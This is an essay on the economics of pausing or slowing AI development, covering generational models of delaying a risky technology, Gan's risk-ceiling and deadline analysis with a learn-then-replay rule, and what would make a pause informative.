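A planner who cared about all generations would accept up to a 58 percent initial chance of danger, because every later generation benefits from what the first ones learn. But the generations could settle on any limit between 28 and 73 percent, depending on what each expects the next to do. A generation may hold back because a safe trial would encourage its successors to keep experimenting while it is old and exposed to the danger. Or it may go ahead because it expects its successors to do so anyway, so it might as well benefit too.

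If people start out thinking the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe and the limit is 30 percent, nobody ever tries it. People in this model learn only from use, so their belief never changes, and the delay becomes permanent without any ban, even if the technology is safe.

In the basic model, the damage lasts for one period and does not reach later generations. Pitsuwan also considers permanent damage, and this reverses the result in the example. The planner would now accept a chance of danger of only 10 percent, while the generations would settle on a limit between 17 and 28 percent. Each counts the damage only during its own lifetime, so it takes risks at its successors' expense. An existential catastrophe is much more like this version, which suggests that living people left to themselves would delay too little. (The model gives the old no reason to favour the technology,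 though, and with life-extending medicine they might be the keenest to go ahead.)

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Gan's paper on risk ceilings concerns a different unknown. A regulator has to write the rules before knowing how productive safety research is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing capability gains could give safety researchers another year or two to work. Gan's model can be used to test what such a proposal would achieve.

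The regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below a ceiling, which in Gan's scenario is about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay would let a rival catch up. Gan expresses the productivity of safety research as a multiple of the value he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

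He first works out when the promises are impossible to keep together:

1. Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times.
2. At a productivity of 1, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
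4. The productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

Below that level, no rule can meet both guarantees. Changing the order of the work doesn't help, because researchers cannot produce the necessary knowledge in time.

Gan then describes a rule that comes close to this limit, which he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research and doesn't make its systems any more capable. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late. Because the lab's computing power has grown over that year, following the path takes only an eighth of it, and the rest goes to safety research. Under this rule, customers get nothing until month 30.

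This rule fulfils both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed and a productivity of 1. Full speed is more dangerous when safety research is less productive, so comparing the two at the same productivity would favour the rule even more. The customers lose all of the value of AI services for the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over five years. More of the safety knowledge comes from the 18 months of development than from the year of waiting, so a pause after which the lab returned to its usual spending on safety would be less effective.

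| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | What the regulator can promise | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | Not both the ceiling and the deadline | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Both, with 12 months of learning first | 13% |
| 1 | Both, with 7.5 months of learning first | 4.1% |

The ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk, because a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

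A ceiling without a deadline can also cause long delays if productivity is low. In one version of the scenario, staying under the ceiling takes 25 months of delay if productivity is half the fitted value, and 52 months if it is a quarter. The total risk is then higher than at full speed, because the world spends so many months just under the ceiling. Rules that fix how a lab divides its computing power avoid the extra delay, but the risk then varies with productivity.

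These numbers, like Gan's earlier results, are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments and his own assumptions, not on measurements. He finds that the two productivity limits don't change if the risk at full speed is 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75, as long as the ceiling falls with it. They depend much more on whether early safety knowledge still works on later systems. If half of that knowledge becomes useless by the end, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at the fitted value.

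Gan's formulas imply that, with the same ceiling and lasting knowledge, a second year of delay would lower the productivity needed for learn-then-replay from 0.69 to about 0.48. Whether Amodei's "year or two" is enough depends on the actual productivity, which nobody has measured.

"Learning" in Gan's model also means something different from learning in Arrow and Fisher's. The lab builds up safety knowledge, but the regulator never finds out how productive the research was and follows the same plan regardless. A regulator who could measure productivity during the first few months could shorten the wait after good results, and lengthen it or decide not to build the final system after bad ones.

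### What makes a delay informative

People are more likely to learn from a delay if they say beforehand what they want to know. The 2023 letter asked developers to wait until "we are confident that their effects will be positive", which states a goal but not what evidence would be enough. Gan's work suggests two narrower questions: how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and how much of that protection remains when systems become more capable.

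People also need a test that can answer the question. Researchers can't measure the hazard by counting existential catastrophes, so they would have to measure something else. They could, for example, plant known faults in AI systems and see how often a safety method finds them, then repeat the test on stronger systems. This would show whether the method keeps working as capability grows, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones. Some questions may have no good test until more capable systems exist, and a pause that begins before then would have to be justified by other benefits.

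Finally, the result has to be able to change a decision. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) propose a two-stage policy in which the regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm immediately or test it in a restricted setting, then uses any test result to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Gan's regulator could shorten the pause if evidence showed that productivity was at least 1, but would have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline if evidence showed that it was below 0.57.

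Even an informative test can be useless if it is too weak to affect the choice. In the two-period example, people should refuse the technology only if the chance of danger is above 50 percent. Suppose a test rejects half of the dangerous technologies and 30 percent of the safe ones. A rejection raises the chance of danger from 30 to about 42 percent, so people should use the technology whether or not the test rejects it. If they wait for the result, they lose the first period's benefits and gain nothing.
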